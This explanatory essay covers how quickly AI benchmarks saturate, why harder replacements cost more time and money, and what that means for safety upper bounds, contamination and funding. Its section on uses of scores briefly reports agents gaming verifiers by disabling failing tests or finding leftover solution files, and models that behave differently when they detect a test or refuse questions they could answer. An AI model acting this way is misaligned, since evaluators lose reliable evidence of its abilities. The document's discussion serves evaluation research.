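# How fast AI benchmarks saturate and what it costs to build harder ones

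## What an AI benchmark is, how it saturates and what goes into building one

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) add in *BetterBench* that a community of researchers must have adopted the set as a shared standard. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, customers consult them when they choose one, and regulators have begun to rely on them too. Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, now reach the top of the scale on many new tests within months or a couple of years, while each harder replacement requires scarcer experts, more money and more preparation. People disagree about whether they can keep building tests fast enough, partly because they disagree about what "saturated" means and what a given benchmark is for.

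### One question, taken apart

MMLU, a 2020 test of general knowledge, contains this high-school mathematics problem: how many numbers are in the list that runs from 25 to 100? The options are 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76, but anyone who subtracts 25 from 100 and forgets that both ends count will choose 75. A single question or task in a benchmark is called an item.

A verifier is the program or person that decides whether an answer is correct. A few lines of code can check this item. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) had the model assign a probability to each of the letters A to D, took the most likely letter as its answer and compared it with the key. Blind guessing gets a quarter of such items right, so the floor is 25%. The ceiling is the highest score a perfect solver could reach. If the key wrongly gave 75 for this item,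 that solver would lose the point and the ceiling would fall below 100%. Headroom is the gap between the best model's score and the ceiling.

A score of 60% means little without a human baseline, which is the measured score or working time of people on the same tasks. The baseline depends heavily on which people are tested. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5% of MMLU right. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would get about 89.8%, using 95th-percentile exam results where they existed and educated guesses where they didn't. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a stricter baseline, in which people work under the same conditions as the model, with the same instructions and tools, and the sample represents adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample would be of little use for a test of dangerous biology. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard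 for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, recommends that developers report how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Working times matter more as tasks get longer. They are used to calculate the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or close copies, in a model's training data. A model trained on the item about the list from 25 to 100 may return 76 from memory. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, warns that scores then overstate a model's ability. MMLU ran this risk from the start because its questions came from free websites, and developers train models on text from the web. Benchmark builders usually guard against contamination with a held-out set of items that they keep secret from model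 developers. If a model does much better on the published items than on comparable secret ones, the published ones were probably in its training data. In 2026 the US standards agency NIST started a programme that tests models on unseen data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

A benchmark problem can be secret from one AI developer but not from another. *Thinking Machines* (2025) reports that OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to nearly all its problems and solutions. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, withheld 50 problems for independent checks. A verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems it had.

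### Five benchmarks

Five benchmarks serve as running cases.

- MMLU consists of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, which graduate and undergraduate students collected from practice exams and other free sources online. The score is the share of correct answers.
- For GPQA, specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 multiple-choice questions that a web search should not give away. The score is again plain accuracy, often on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it.
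- Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, took 2,294 programming tasks from bug reports and feature requests that users had filed with 12 open-source Python projects. The model edits the project's code, and a task counts as solved if the edited code passes the tests that go with it.
- FrontierMath, in the version of June 2026 that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* documents, holds 338 original problems by mathematicians, a typical one of which takes a specialist several hours. The model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and each correct answer earns one point.
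- Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, gathered 2,500 short-answer and multiple-choice questions in over a hundred subjects from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. Another AI model compares each answer with the key and allows for differences of form, such as a decimal in place of a fraction.

### When is a benchmark saturated?

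The simplest test for saturation is a fixed score. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, count a benchmark as saturated once a model has reached 80% accuracy on it. Anyone can apply this test to published results, but the 80% threshold is arbitrary.

Other researchers compare models with people. Hendrycks and colleagues justified a new test in 2020 partly by saying that models had reached human level on the old ones. But the human level depends on who is tested and how the results are counted. Experts scored 65% on GPQA, or 74% after discounting questions they later recognised as flawed. Skilled non-experts scored 34%, with more than half an hour per question and free use of the web. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation of a British government testing package, gives the expert score as 65% in its introduction and 69.7% beside its results on the Diamond subset.

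*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) replaces both yardsticks with a definition that it also turns into a statistical index. It counts a benchmark as saturated when scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the ceiling. Matching human performance is not enough, because models can pass that level and still differ measurably from one another. A tie among the best models far below the ceiling is stagnation rather than saturation, and a better generation of models may spread the scores out again.

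Four invented benchmarks, each with 1,000 items, show how much these readings can differ. At that size, a gap of less than about three or four points between two models may be due to chance.

| Benchmark | Ceiling | Experts | Three best models | Has a model reached 80%? | Has a model matched experts? | Are the best models inseparable near the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 95% | 91%, 86%, 81% | Yes | No | No |
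| B | 96% | 65% | 76%, 70%, 63% | No | Yes | No |
| C | 78% | 70% | 77%, 77%, 76% | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | 97% | 85% | 31%, 30%, 30% | No | No | No (stagnant) |

More than a fifth of C's answer key is wrong, so even a perfect solver would score below 80%. Anyone who uses a fixed score as the threshold will always list C as unsolved, although it no longer distinguishes between models. A and B still rank models well. Real benchmark results don't include the ceiling, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in. This makes a case like D hard to tell from a case like C by scores alone, and they concede that it often blurs the line between stagnation and saturation.

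A benchmark is saturated in the strict sense when the best models score near the ceiling and their scores no longer distinguish them, as has happened with C. A benchmark's useful life is the time from its release to that point.

### From idea to release

Lead time is the time from the decision to build a benchmark to its release. It starts with an idea of what to measure. As Jimenez and colleagues write near the start of their paper, the tasks must be too hard for current models, but the answers must be easy to check.

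The builders then have to find or write the items. For SWE-bench, they scraped about 90,000 existing pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They ran the tests before and after each change and discarded tasks that would not install or run, and those in which no test went from failing to passing. About one in 40 of the pull requests remained. Humanity's Last Exam instead required each contributor to supply an original question, a short answer and a full written solution. The organisers barred open-ended questions and any that a quick search could answer.

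Builders of hard benchmarks also test their questions on current models. Phan and colleagues did this before any human review, presumably because it is easier to run a model than to find a specialist. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions that the models failed went on to review. They acknowledge that this filter makes scores at release low partly by design. The filter also becomes outdated as new models appear during the review, because the builders selected the questions using older ones.

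Answers need checking separately from difficulty, because a question with a wrong answer key will stump every model. Reviewers with graduate degrees gave each surviving question for Humanity's Last Exam one to three rounds of feedback to improve it, and then organisers and trained reviewers approved the final set in a second stage. Mined tasks also need checking. According to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024), OpenAI and the SWE-bench team later produced SWE-bench Verified, a more reliable version, because some of the original tasks had vague descriptions, overly specific tests or software that was hard to set up. Phan and colleagues opened a public review period after releasing Humanity's Last Exam, and Epoch AI issued its 2026 version of FrontierMath to correct errors in the earlier one.

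To get a human baseline, the builders must recruit people who did not write the questions and have them take the test. The MMLU question about a list of numbers takes seconds to answer, while a FrontierMath problem could take a specialist a day or more, and the specialist might still fail.

The software that runs a benchmark can change scores considerably. It has to present each item, give the model whatever tools the rules allow, and collect and score the answer. On FrontierMath, the model may run Python code and use up to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) before the conversation ends. Epoch AI found that three older models scored between 13% and 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not put their answers in the required format. In another case, Epoch AI's own runs of a model averaged 55% on the same questions, while the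 developer had reported 65%. Epoch AI attributes the difference to evaluation settings.

When builders release a benchmark, they decide how much of it to make public. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions and a separate private set, while Epoch AI has made twelve FrontierMath problems public. Reuel and colleagues recommend encrypting test items or attaching a unique identifier that lets developers find them in training data and remove them.

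The stages can overlap or happen in a different order, but their total length matters because models keep improving in the meantime. Suppose a benchmark has a lead time of 18 months and a useful life of 12. A team that starts each benchmark only when the last one saturates will have no usable benchmark for 18 months out of every 30. To avoid the gap, it must start the next benchmark six months before releasing the current one, which means guessing how good models will be a year and a half later.

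### What people do with the scores

Whether builders can keep pace may have a different answer for each of the three main uses of a benchmark.

One use of a benchmark is to rank models, which requires a test that separates them. Tests A and B in the table are suitable for this, unlike C and D. Contamination is a serious problem for ranking because it can place one model above another that is equally capable.

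A safety tester may want to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice to make a pathogen. A low score puts an upper bound on the model's ability only if the testers tried hard to get its best performance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, warns that weak efforts can lead evaluators to miss capabilities. A model may refuse a question it could have answered, or behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. A high score does not prove that the model could do the harmful thing in practice, but the tester can no longer use that benchmark to rule it out. If the items in the table concerned dangerous knowledge, B could no longer serve this purpose, because models already beat the experts on it, even though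 it still ranks them well. D would be useless for ranking but would still offer some reassurance. Contamination matters less here because it raises scores and so tends to cause false alarms.

Benchmarks also serve as targets. Reuel and colleagues say one reason developers run them is to find weaknesses that can guide further development. A self-improving agent would go further, altering its own code or training and keeping the changes that raise its benchmark score. For this use, a large supply of automatically scored tasks matters more than having tasks written by the world's best specialists. The SWE-bench method suits it well because it works on any Python project with little human labour. The weak point is the verifier, the program that scores the tasks. Models sometimes pass by disabling a failing test or finding a solution file left in the test environment, and the International Network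 for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists both among common problems. An evaluator who reads the transcripts can catch such a trick and discount the result. But an agent that trains against the same verifier is rewarded every time the trick works, so its score can keep rising without any improvement in its ability.

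## The case that benchmark builders are falling behind

Pessimists about benchmarks worry most about upper bounds, the evidence that a model cannot do something. Under their safety policies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind justify releasing a model partly by showing that it lacks dangerous abilities. A low score on a hard benchmark used to be the most concrete evidence of this. In spring 2026 a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, argued that benchmarks were becoming less able to provide such evidence and that new ones would not fix this for long. This was the researcher's personal opinion, not METR's official view.

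The researcher credits builders with producing a wave of harder tests in 2025, after models saturated those of 2024. The new tests covered web research, office work and command-line programming, and METR added its time-horizon method. For a while, the best models scored low enough on these tests for developers to cite the results. By early 2026, many of the new tests were close to saturation too.

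### When a model passes the hardest tasks

METR's test suite is becoming less able to set an upper limit on what models can do. It has 228 tasks, which take people from a few minutes or less to many hours. As the newsletter Understanding AI explains, METR needs both tasks that a model can complete and harder ones that it can't in order to estimate the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, completed some of the hardest tasks. METR estimated its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can handle, at 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval extended to 60 hours.

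*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* (2026), a critique of the method, traces the width of that interval to the mix of tasks. People finish 82 of the 228 tasks in under four minutes, and Opus 4.6 completed 98% of those, so they give almost no help in deciding whether its time horizon is 12 hours or 60. The informative tasks are those a model completes about half the time, and the suite had few of these for Opus 4.6. The critics asked why METR, which has the money, did not add more long tasks. A METR employee replied that the organisation was working on it, but that long tasks are hard to make and take more than money. The employee also accepted that the model's real time horizon was longer than the suite could accurately measure.

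The missing upper bound affects forecasts as well as safety claims. Understanding AI points out that time horizons seemed to be growing faster in early 2026 than before, but nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

### Sixteen researchers in place of a test

Anthropic faced the same difficulty in deciding how dangerous Opus 4.6 was. Its safety policy sorts models into levels, and models that reach level 4 (ASL-4) need stricter safeguards than those below it. Anthropic had used tests to rule out level-4 abilities in earlier models, but Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests. The company then surveyed 16 of its researchers on whether the model could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher. They said no, and according to the METR researcher, Anthropic kept the model below level 4 because of this survey.

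A survey like this has the advantage that its respondents know what the job involves, including the parts that are hard to turn into a self-contained task with an automatic score. But they work for the company whose product they are judging, and the METR researcher thinks outsiders may understandably distrust the result. Asking 160 employees instead of 16 would not remove that objection. An outside group with access to the model can rerun a benchmark, but it can't reproduce the private judgement of Anthropic's staff. A yes-or-no question also gives little warning. Scores on a good benchmark might climb from 20% to 50% over a year, while the survey answer could stay at "no" until a release changes it to "yes".

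The episode shows what a developer may fall back on when tests run out. But it concerns one ability, the automation of AI research, at one company, and it doesn't show that tests for other dangers had run out by then.

### Time that money cannot buy

The METR researcher agrees that people should build harder benchmarks, but each one costs more than the last. Just paying specialists to work through a set of very long tasks, so that builders know how long the tasks take, could cost upwards of a million dollars. Few people on either side dispute that costs are rising. According to Epoch AI's otherwise optimistic *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), reasoning benchmarks made of text-only questions that are easy to grade and that experts can answer within several hours are now obsolete, and their replacements take more time and money.

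Lead time is a separate problem, because some of the work has to be done in sequence no matter how much money is available. The host of Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* summarized the pessimists' fear that a team will spend six months on a benchmark and find it saturated on the day of release. Something close to this happened with MirrorCode, a benchmark developed by METR and Epoch AI in which a model must recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. The METR employee who answered the critics wrote that models seemed to have partly saturated the benchmark during development. By the time of METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), AI agents were completing MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks.

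Builders could design benchmarks for more capable future models, but they would need to predict how capable those models will be. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR staff member reviews forecasts for the year made on 14 January. Within weeks, those about software engineering seemed much too conservative. Even someone who follows the field for a living would probably have made a benchmark too easy by relying on them.

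The METR researcher bases a forecast on the rising cost and slow pace of building benchmarks. If AI progress continues at its current rate, then by mid-2027 it is likely that no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in a frontier model. The researcher gives no calculation for the date, so it is best read as an informed guess. Old tests might still be useful for ranking models in 2027, and the forecast does not cover tests built that year. It could also hold even if every model failed some older benchmark, because failure on an open problem in number theory, for example, would not show whether a model can help to make a pathogen. The forecast would be wrong if, in mid-2027, the best models still scored low on a test of some dangerous ability from 2026 or earlier, after testers had tried hard to get the models' best performance.

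The researcher considers other kinds of evidence and finds each slow or hard to trust. Uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI, are closer to real use than benchmarks are. But they are hard to organise, and one on biological weapons took months, by which time developers may have released a better model. METR's method for measuring uplift among programmers had also become less reliable. Outside forecasters may not know enough about the newest models. Auditors with access to a company's internal information would know more, but such arrangements were at an early stage when the researcher wrote, and they work only if the public trusts the auditors. METR's June report already combined open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's own infrastructure, with public information about how AI performs in real use and noteworthy absences of evidence.

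Better tests also cannot guarantee the reassurance people expect from upper bounds, because that reassurance depends on the models being below the dangerous level. If models keep improving, they will at some point reach that level, and an accurate benchmark will then show it.

### A benchmark as an asset that wears out

Esposito and Zhang (2026) build an economic model of a related worry in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. They use "ceiling" to mean the exhaustion of a benchmark's useful items, not the highest score a perfect solver could get. They write an AI model's score as its true quality, plus any systematic bias, plus random noise divided by a number B, which they call the benchmark's validity. Halving the validity therefore doubles the typical noise. The noise contributes σ²/B² to the variance of the score, where σ is the typical size of the noise when B is 1.

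A benchmark's validity is the sum of its items' contributions. Each item contributes φ(θ − c)(1 − z), multiplied by a weight for its importance, where θ is the item's difficulty and c is the capability of frontier models. The function φ is largest when θ equals c and shrinks as they move apart, because an item that every model solves or every model fails does not help distinguish between models. The variable z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how familiar developers or their models have become with the item, through contamination or tuning to the benchmark's format.

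For example, suppose a benchmark has five equally weighted items of difficulty 1 to 5, none of which has leaked. Let φ be 1 when difficulty matches capability, 0.5 when they are one step apart and 0 when they are further apart, and let σ be 2 points.

| Frontier capability (c) | Contributions of items 1 to 5 | Validity (B) | Typical noise in a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 1.3 points |
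| 3 | 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0 | 2 | 1 point |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | 1.5 | 1.3 points |
| 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 points |

When capability reaches 6, only the hardest item still distinguishes between models. If that item has also leaked, with z at 0.8, validity drops to 0.1 and the typical noise rises to 20 points, so a five-point gap between two models means almost nothing. Esposito and Zhang call this the concentration of signal in the hard tail. METR's suite is an example: it still included the 82 shortest tasks when Opus 4.6 was tested, but they no longer helped distinguish between models.

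The table also shows validity rising from 1.5 to 2 as capability goes from 1 to 3, because the models become able to solve harder items. This does not fit the account of steady decline. A benchmark on which every model starts near zero should likewise become more informative once some models begin to solve it. Later in their paper, Esposito and Zhang assume that progress at the frontier always makes validity decline faster. That assumption fits an older benchmark but contradicts their own formula when applied to a new one.

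The model is also less useful for upper bounds than for rankings. When capability is 3, item 5 contributes nothing to a ranking, since every AI model fails it. But like test D in the earlier table of invented benchmarks, it may still reassure a safety tester that capability is below a certain level.

The model also leaves out lead time. Enough spending on good experts restores validity without any delay that depends on how long an item takes to build. Suppose the builders of the five-item benchmark see capability at 6 and start work on an item of difficulty 6. If the item were ready at once, validity would go back up to 1.5. If capability reaches 8 before they finish, the item adds nothing to the ranking. They could build an item of difficulty 8 instead, but it would also add nothing if progress stalled at 6. This is the METR researcher's point about serial time, and it would hold even if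 the experts worked for free.

### Does the cost of an item rise ever faster?

A useful new item must be about as difficult as frontier models are capable, a level called c. Replacing an item therefore costs roughly C(c), where C(θ) is the lowest cost of producing an item of difficulty θ. Esposito and Zhang assume that this cost rises with difficulty at an increasing rate, because few people combine deep knowledge of a field with a sense of how AI models fail and the skill to write a sound question. They argue that ten thousand ordinary evaluators can't replace a hundred excellent ones, because the ordinary evaluators would produce many items that are too easy.

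Replacement gets more expensive as models improve if the first derivative of cost with respect to difficulty, C′, is positive. It gets more expensive at an increasing rate if the second derivative, C″, is also positive. The second condition does not imply the first. For example, a cost of (θ − 10)² has a positive second derivative everywhere, but it falls until difficulty reaches 10. The third derivative doesn't matter. Esposito and Zhang assume both conditions, which means that harder items cost increasingly more. It follows that keeping up with better models costs increasingly more, as they conclude, but this adds little to the assumption.

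Whether the assumption is true depends on how one measures difficulty. Suppose an item costs $100 to produce for each hour an expert needs to complete it, so that items of 8, 16 and 32 hours cost $800, $1,600 and $3,200. The cost rises in a straight line if difficulty is measured in hours, but it curves upwards if difficulty is measured in doublings, because the first doubling adds $800 and the second adds $1,600. Esposito and Zhang don't give difficulty a unit or fit a scale to any benchmark. Their function φ could supply a unit, because it requires a one-step gap to reduce an item's usefulness by the same amount at every level. Psychometricians build scales for exams on a similar principle.

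METR measures the difficulty of a task by the time a human expert would need to complete it. By that measure, the pessimists' argument doesn't require costs to rise faster than task length. If time horizons keep doubling at regular intervals, a cost proportional to task length will double just as often. One commenter on the critique of METR's method expects the difficulty of building and timing tasks to grow exponentially, and adds that long tasks also become less valid, because most jobs of more than 16 hours are not self-contained.

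Hours are an imperfect measure, though. Another commenter on the critique calls a 16-hour task basically two 8-hour tasks stapled together. To the extent that this is true, the task costs twice as much to time but needs no rarer kind of expert, so the scarcity that worries Esposito and Zhang does not apply. A long task may also be quick to write. One person who contributed a task of about 20 hours to METR's suite recalls devising it in less time than that. Most of the work was putting it into METR's required format and recruiting and managing someone to try it. This is a single recollection, but it suggests that checking and timing a task may be more expensive than coming up with a rare idea for one.

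### What the wage data can show

Esposito and Zhang use pay records from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work, as evidence of scarcity. The records cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned about 15% to 25% more per hour on the platform than they reported earning in their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. The gap remained large when Esposito and Zhang also adjusted for how long the tasks took.

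This is decent evidence that harder work pays better, but weaker evidence about benchmarks. Micro1 sells this labour, so it has an interest in portraying it as scarce and valuable. The tasks are AI training and evaluation work in general, and few of them may have involved writing benchmark items. The measure of difficulty also includes completion time and the spread of quality scores, so it doesn't measure only how rare the necessary judgement is.

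Esposito and Zhang say the gap reflects their steeply rising cost curve in the market, but a gap between two groups can't show the shape of a curve. Premiums of 10%, 19%, 29% and 38% from the easiest quarter of tasks to the hardest would rise in almost a straight line, while premiums of 10%, 12%, 17% and 38% would rise more and more steeply. Both series have a gap of 28 points and an average within the reported range. Even publishing all four figures wouldn't settle the question, because the quarters only rank tasks by difficulty, and the step from the first to the second may not be as large as the step from the third to the fourth. Esposito and Zhang do report that some workers on the hardest tasks earn 35% to 50% extra and those on routine tasks earn almost no premium, but this shows how pay varies among workers rather than how cost varies with difficulty.

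The effect is also small. With the invented premiums above, a lawyer who earns $100 an hour in her main job would get $110 for the easiest tasks and $138 for the hardest, about a quarter more. If a new benchmark costs ten times as much as its predecessor, premiums like these explain very little of the increase. The rest has to come from longer hours, more reviewers, more rejected questions or the software around the tasks.

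A cost curve also doesn't capture the possibility that builders don't know what to build. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, a review of the benchmarking industry, grants that raising scores is expensive but says that people have a much clearer idea of how to do it than of how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. If that is right, a developer with a target can spend more on reaching it, while a builder may have the budget and the experts and still lack a good idea of what to measure. This is one experienced observer's judgement, and it would be hard to test. It fits the Anthropic episode, in which the company could improve its model more readily than it could find a new test to rule out the automation of its own research.

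### Who pays for the next one?

Esposito and Zhang's last step concerns incentives. Regulators, customers and rival developers can all use a good public benchmark without paying for it. The builder therefore captures only a share, α, of the value, and stops investing when that share no longer covers the cost of the next improvement. An invented builder who is considering four successive sets of hard questions, and who captures 30% of their value, would face these figures, in millions of dollars:

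| Set of questions | Cost | Value to everyone | Value to the builder (α = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Second | 2 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Third | 3 | 3.5 | 1.05 |
| Fourth | 4 | 2 | 0.6 |

Society would gain from the first three sets, but the builder will pay only for the first. The logic is standard and hard to fault, but how much it matters depends on the size of α, which Esposito and Zhang list as an open question. A builder may capture more than they suppose. They treat a benchmark as a public good, which nobody can be kept from using and which doesn't wear out with use. A held-out set meets neither condition, because its owner can charge developers for a test and every exposure of an item makes it less useful to the next tester.

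Developers have their own reasons to pay for benchmarks, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath, but Esposito and Zhang see a risk in this funding. A company gains if a benchmark emphasises what its models do well, and it can influence which subjects are included and when an unflattering test is retired without tampering with any scores. Esposito and Zhang would prefer public funding for institutes that are independent of the developers. These institutes would keep their live questions secret but publish how they choose experts, how they check for contamination and when they withdraw old items.

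Rising costs make the shortfall worse. If every cost in the table triples while the values stay the same, the builder pays for nothing, although society would still gain from the first set. If the values triple too, the builder pays for one set again. Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, suspects that value will keep pace with cost.

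## The case that money, ingenuity and AI help can keep pace

Adamczewski made that guess in 2026 on Epoch AI's podcast, talking with Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team. Both accept that benchmarks are getting more expensive, but they expect builders to keep up. As models become more powerful, it matters more what they can do, so people should be willing to pay more to find out. Models still fail plenty of useful tasks, any of which could become a benchmark. Builders have also recovered from sudden jumps in ability before. Burnham comes close to calling the present a golden age, because there was little to measure when models could do little.

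The METR researcher's essay, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), is specifically about upper bounds, while Burnham and Adamczewski discuss benchmarks for any purpose. Benchmark builders could therefore keep pace in Burnham's sense and still fail to give safety testers what they need.

### Five minutes of revenue

Adamczewski argues that a benchmark's cost matters only relative to its benefit. If every existing benchmark were saturated, the one team with a working test would have something extremely valuable. Burnham suggests judging benchmark spending as a percentage of AI companies' revenue, and by that measure even the expensive benchmarks are cheap. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts annualized revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Their combined revenue is about $12 million an hour, so the $1 million that the METR researcher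 quotes for timing a set of very long tasks is about five minutes' revenue.

The industry could therefore pay, but it may not, and the money may not go to public tests. Burnham assumes that AI companies already have well-funded internal benchmarks and don't follow the results of small outside groups closely. If so, much of the spending goes to tests that outsiders can't see or rerun. Those tests help a company improve its product without helping a regulator check the company's claims about it.

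A benchmark may also be less useful than the people who pay for it expect. Adamczewski's example is GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, which the company hoped would give early warning of automation. Adamczewski guesses that it cost millions of dollars, yet models' rising scores on it have not shown up in productivity statistics. In 2020, Adamczewski would also have expected models that could answer half the questions on a test like GPQA to affect the economy much more than they did.

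Burnham replies that people read too much into the scores. A high score on GDPval means that a model can do self-contained office tasks, and Burnham finds that models have become much better at these. That is a reasonable defence of the benchmark's accuracy, but an employer or government that wants to know whether jobs will disappear should pay less for a test that covers only such tasks.

### Who pays for Epoch AI's benchmarks?

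The nonprofit Epoch AI has disclosed who paid for its benchmark work. The table combines the benchmark projects listed in Epoch AI's *Funders* with an early donation disclosed in its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

| Who paid | When | What for | Published amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nat Friedman, an investor | Not stated | FrontierMath pilot | None |
| OpenAI | 2024–25 | Developing FrontierMath | None |
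| Anthropic | 2024 | Small pilot for a new benchmark | None |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor | January 2025 | Pilot for a new benchmark | $200,000 |
| Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic grantmaker | March 2025 | Improvements to FrontierMath | $70,000 |
| METR | 2025 | A software engineering benchmark | None |
| Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation | December 2025 | Pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems | None |
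| OpenAI | 2026 | FrontierMath data audit; verifier for Open Problems | None |

Most donations to Epoch AI are not tied to a benchmark. Coefficient Giving has given about $48 million since 2022, mainly as general support for the group's research. Its largest grants were $6.9 million in April 2023, $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. This growth fits Adamczewski's expectation that funding will rise with costs. But Coefficient Giving accounts for about 96% of the donations with a published amount, so the growth mostly reflects one grantmaker's judgement. A benchmark builder that Coefficient Giving turned down might find it much harder to raise money.

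Commercial demand is narrower. Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers for Open Problems, a collection of unsolved mathematical problems, and uses the proceeds to expand the collection. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page for the collection, OpenAI is the only buyer so far. OpenAI also commissioned and owns 300 questions for the original FrontierMath. Epoch AI later promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. A developer will evidently pay for a hard test, but it may want to own the questions as well as see the results.

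Even a well-supported group can run short of money. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that in September 2026 the group dropped some of the standard runs planned for a public board-game benchmark, partly for budget reasons. By comparison, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter. The $22.7 million grant came a month after Epoch AI dropped the runs and may have eased the problem.

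### Half a day with a model

Burnham's rule for finding the next benchmark is to pick a task that someone might want an AI system to do today and spend half a day trying to get a model to do it. If the model still fails, the task can be turned into a benchmark.

In a May 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Burnham also suggested that benchmark builders give up text-only questions, short tasks or easy grading, or else set problems beyond human experts. Giving up text-only questions still took little effort. At a staff retreat, Burnham's colleagues labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual and asked which step first uses each part. The best models scored around 40%, while people seemed able to finish the exercise in well under half an hour. Hard-to-grade work costs more to test, but builders can sometimes use judges who are already marking human work. At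 the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' proofs.

One weakness of the rule is that half a day may not be a fair attempt. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, places models in unfamiliar turn-based games where they must work out the goal. The programmer Simon Willison notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's default software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, which lets the model reuse its earlier reasoning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Someone who tried only the default software would have concluded that more than a third of the benchmark was still beyond the model.

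A task that models fail when builders start work on a benchmark may no longer be hard when they finish. Epoch AI also tests whether models can find assembly mistakes in photographs of IKEA furniture. The best model got 28% right in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra got about 80% right in September 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026). A team that saw the first result and spent ten months building a large benchmark around the task would have released it with little headroom.

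AI has been slower to master ordinary office work. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand parts of the job to AI, but it failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger set of the organisation's regular tasks, from graphic design to planning research, on which the two leading models averaged 65% by October. Part of the rise may come from the change of tasks, so the rise is not a clean measure of progress. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that November's two strongest models, both newer versions, still did not meet the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. Burnham is right that useful failures are easy to find, but it is harder to know which will last long enough to be worth building a benchmark around.

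### Trial balloons

Burnham suggests that builders test an idea before putting much work into it. They should first try a task on a current model by hand, for example by seeing how far a coding agent gets, then publish a few of the harder tasks they have in mind and keep adding more. If models solve the early tasks, the builders can drop the idea. Adamczewski thinks benchmarks have been slow partly because academics tend to work in private for months until they have a polished paper, and would prefer steady public revisions, as in open-source software. Adamczewski would also shorten the rest of the work by dividing it among more people and using AI, which may already double the speed.

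A hypothetical example shows how much trials can save. A group has ten ideas for benchmarks, each of which would cost $500,000 to build in full, and models will master six of them before the benchmarks are finished. Building all ten would cost $5 million, or $1.25 million for each of the four that are still useful. If the group first spends $10,000 on a trial of each idea, and the trials rule out four of the six that models will master, it pays for ten trials and six full benchmarks. The total falls to $3.1 million, or $775,000 for each useful benchmark.

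The group still has only four working benchmarks, though, and none of them is ready any sooner. Trials are worth running because the group can spend the savings on more ideas, but they reduce wasted money more than lead time. Even with trials, the group spent a million dollars on two ideas that passed and later failed.

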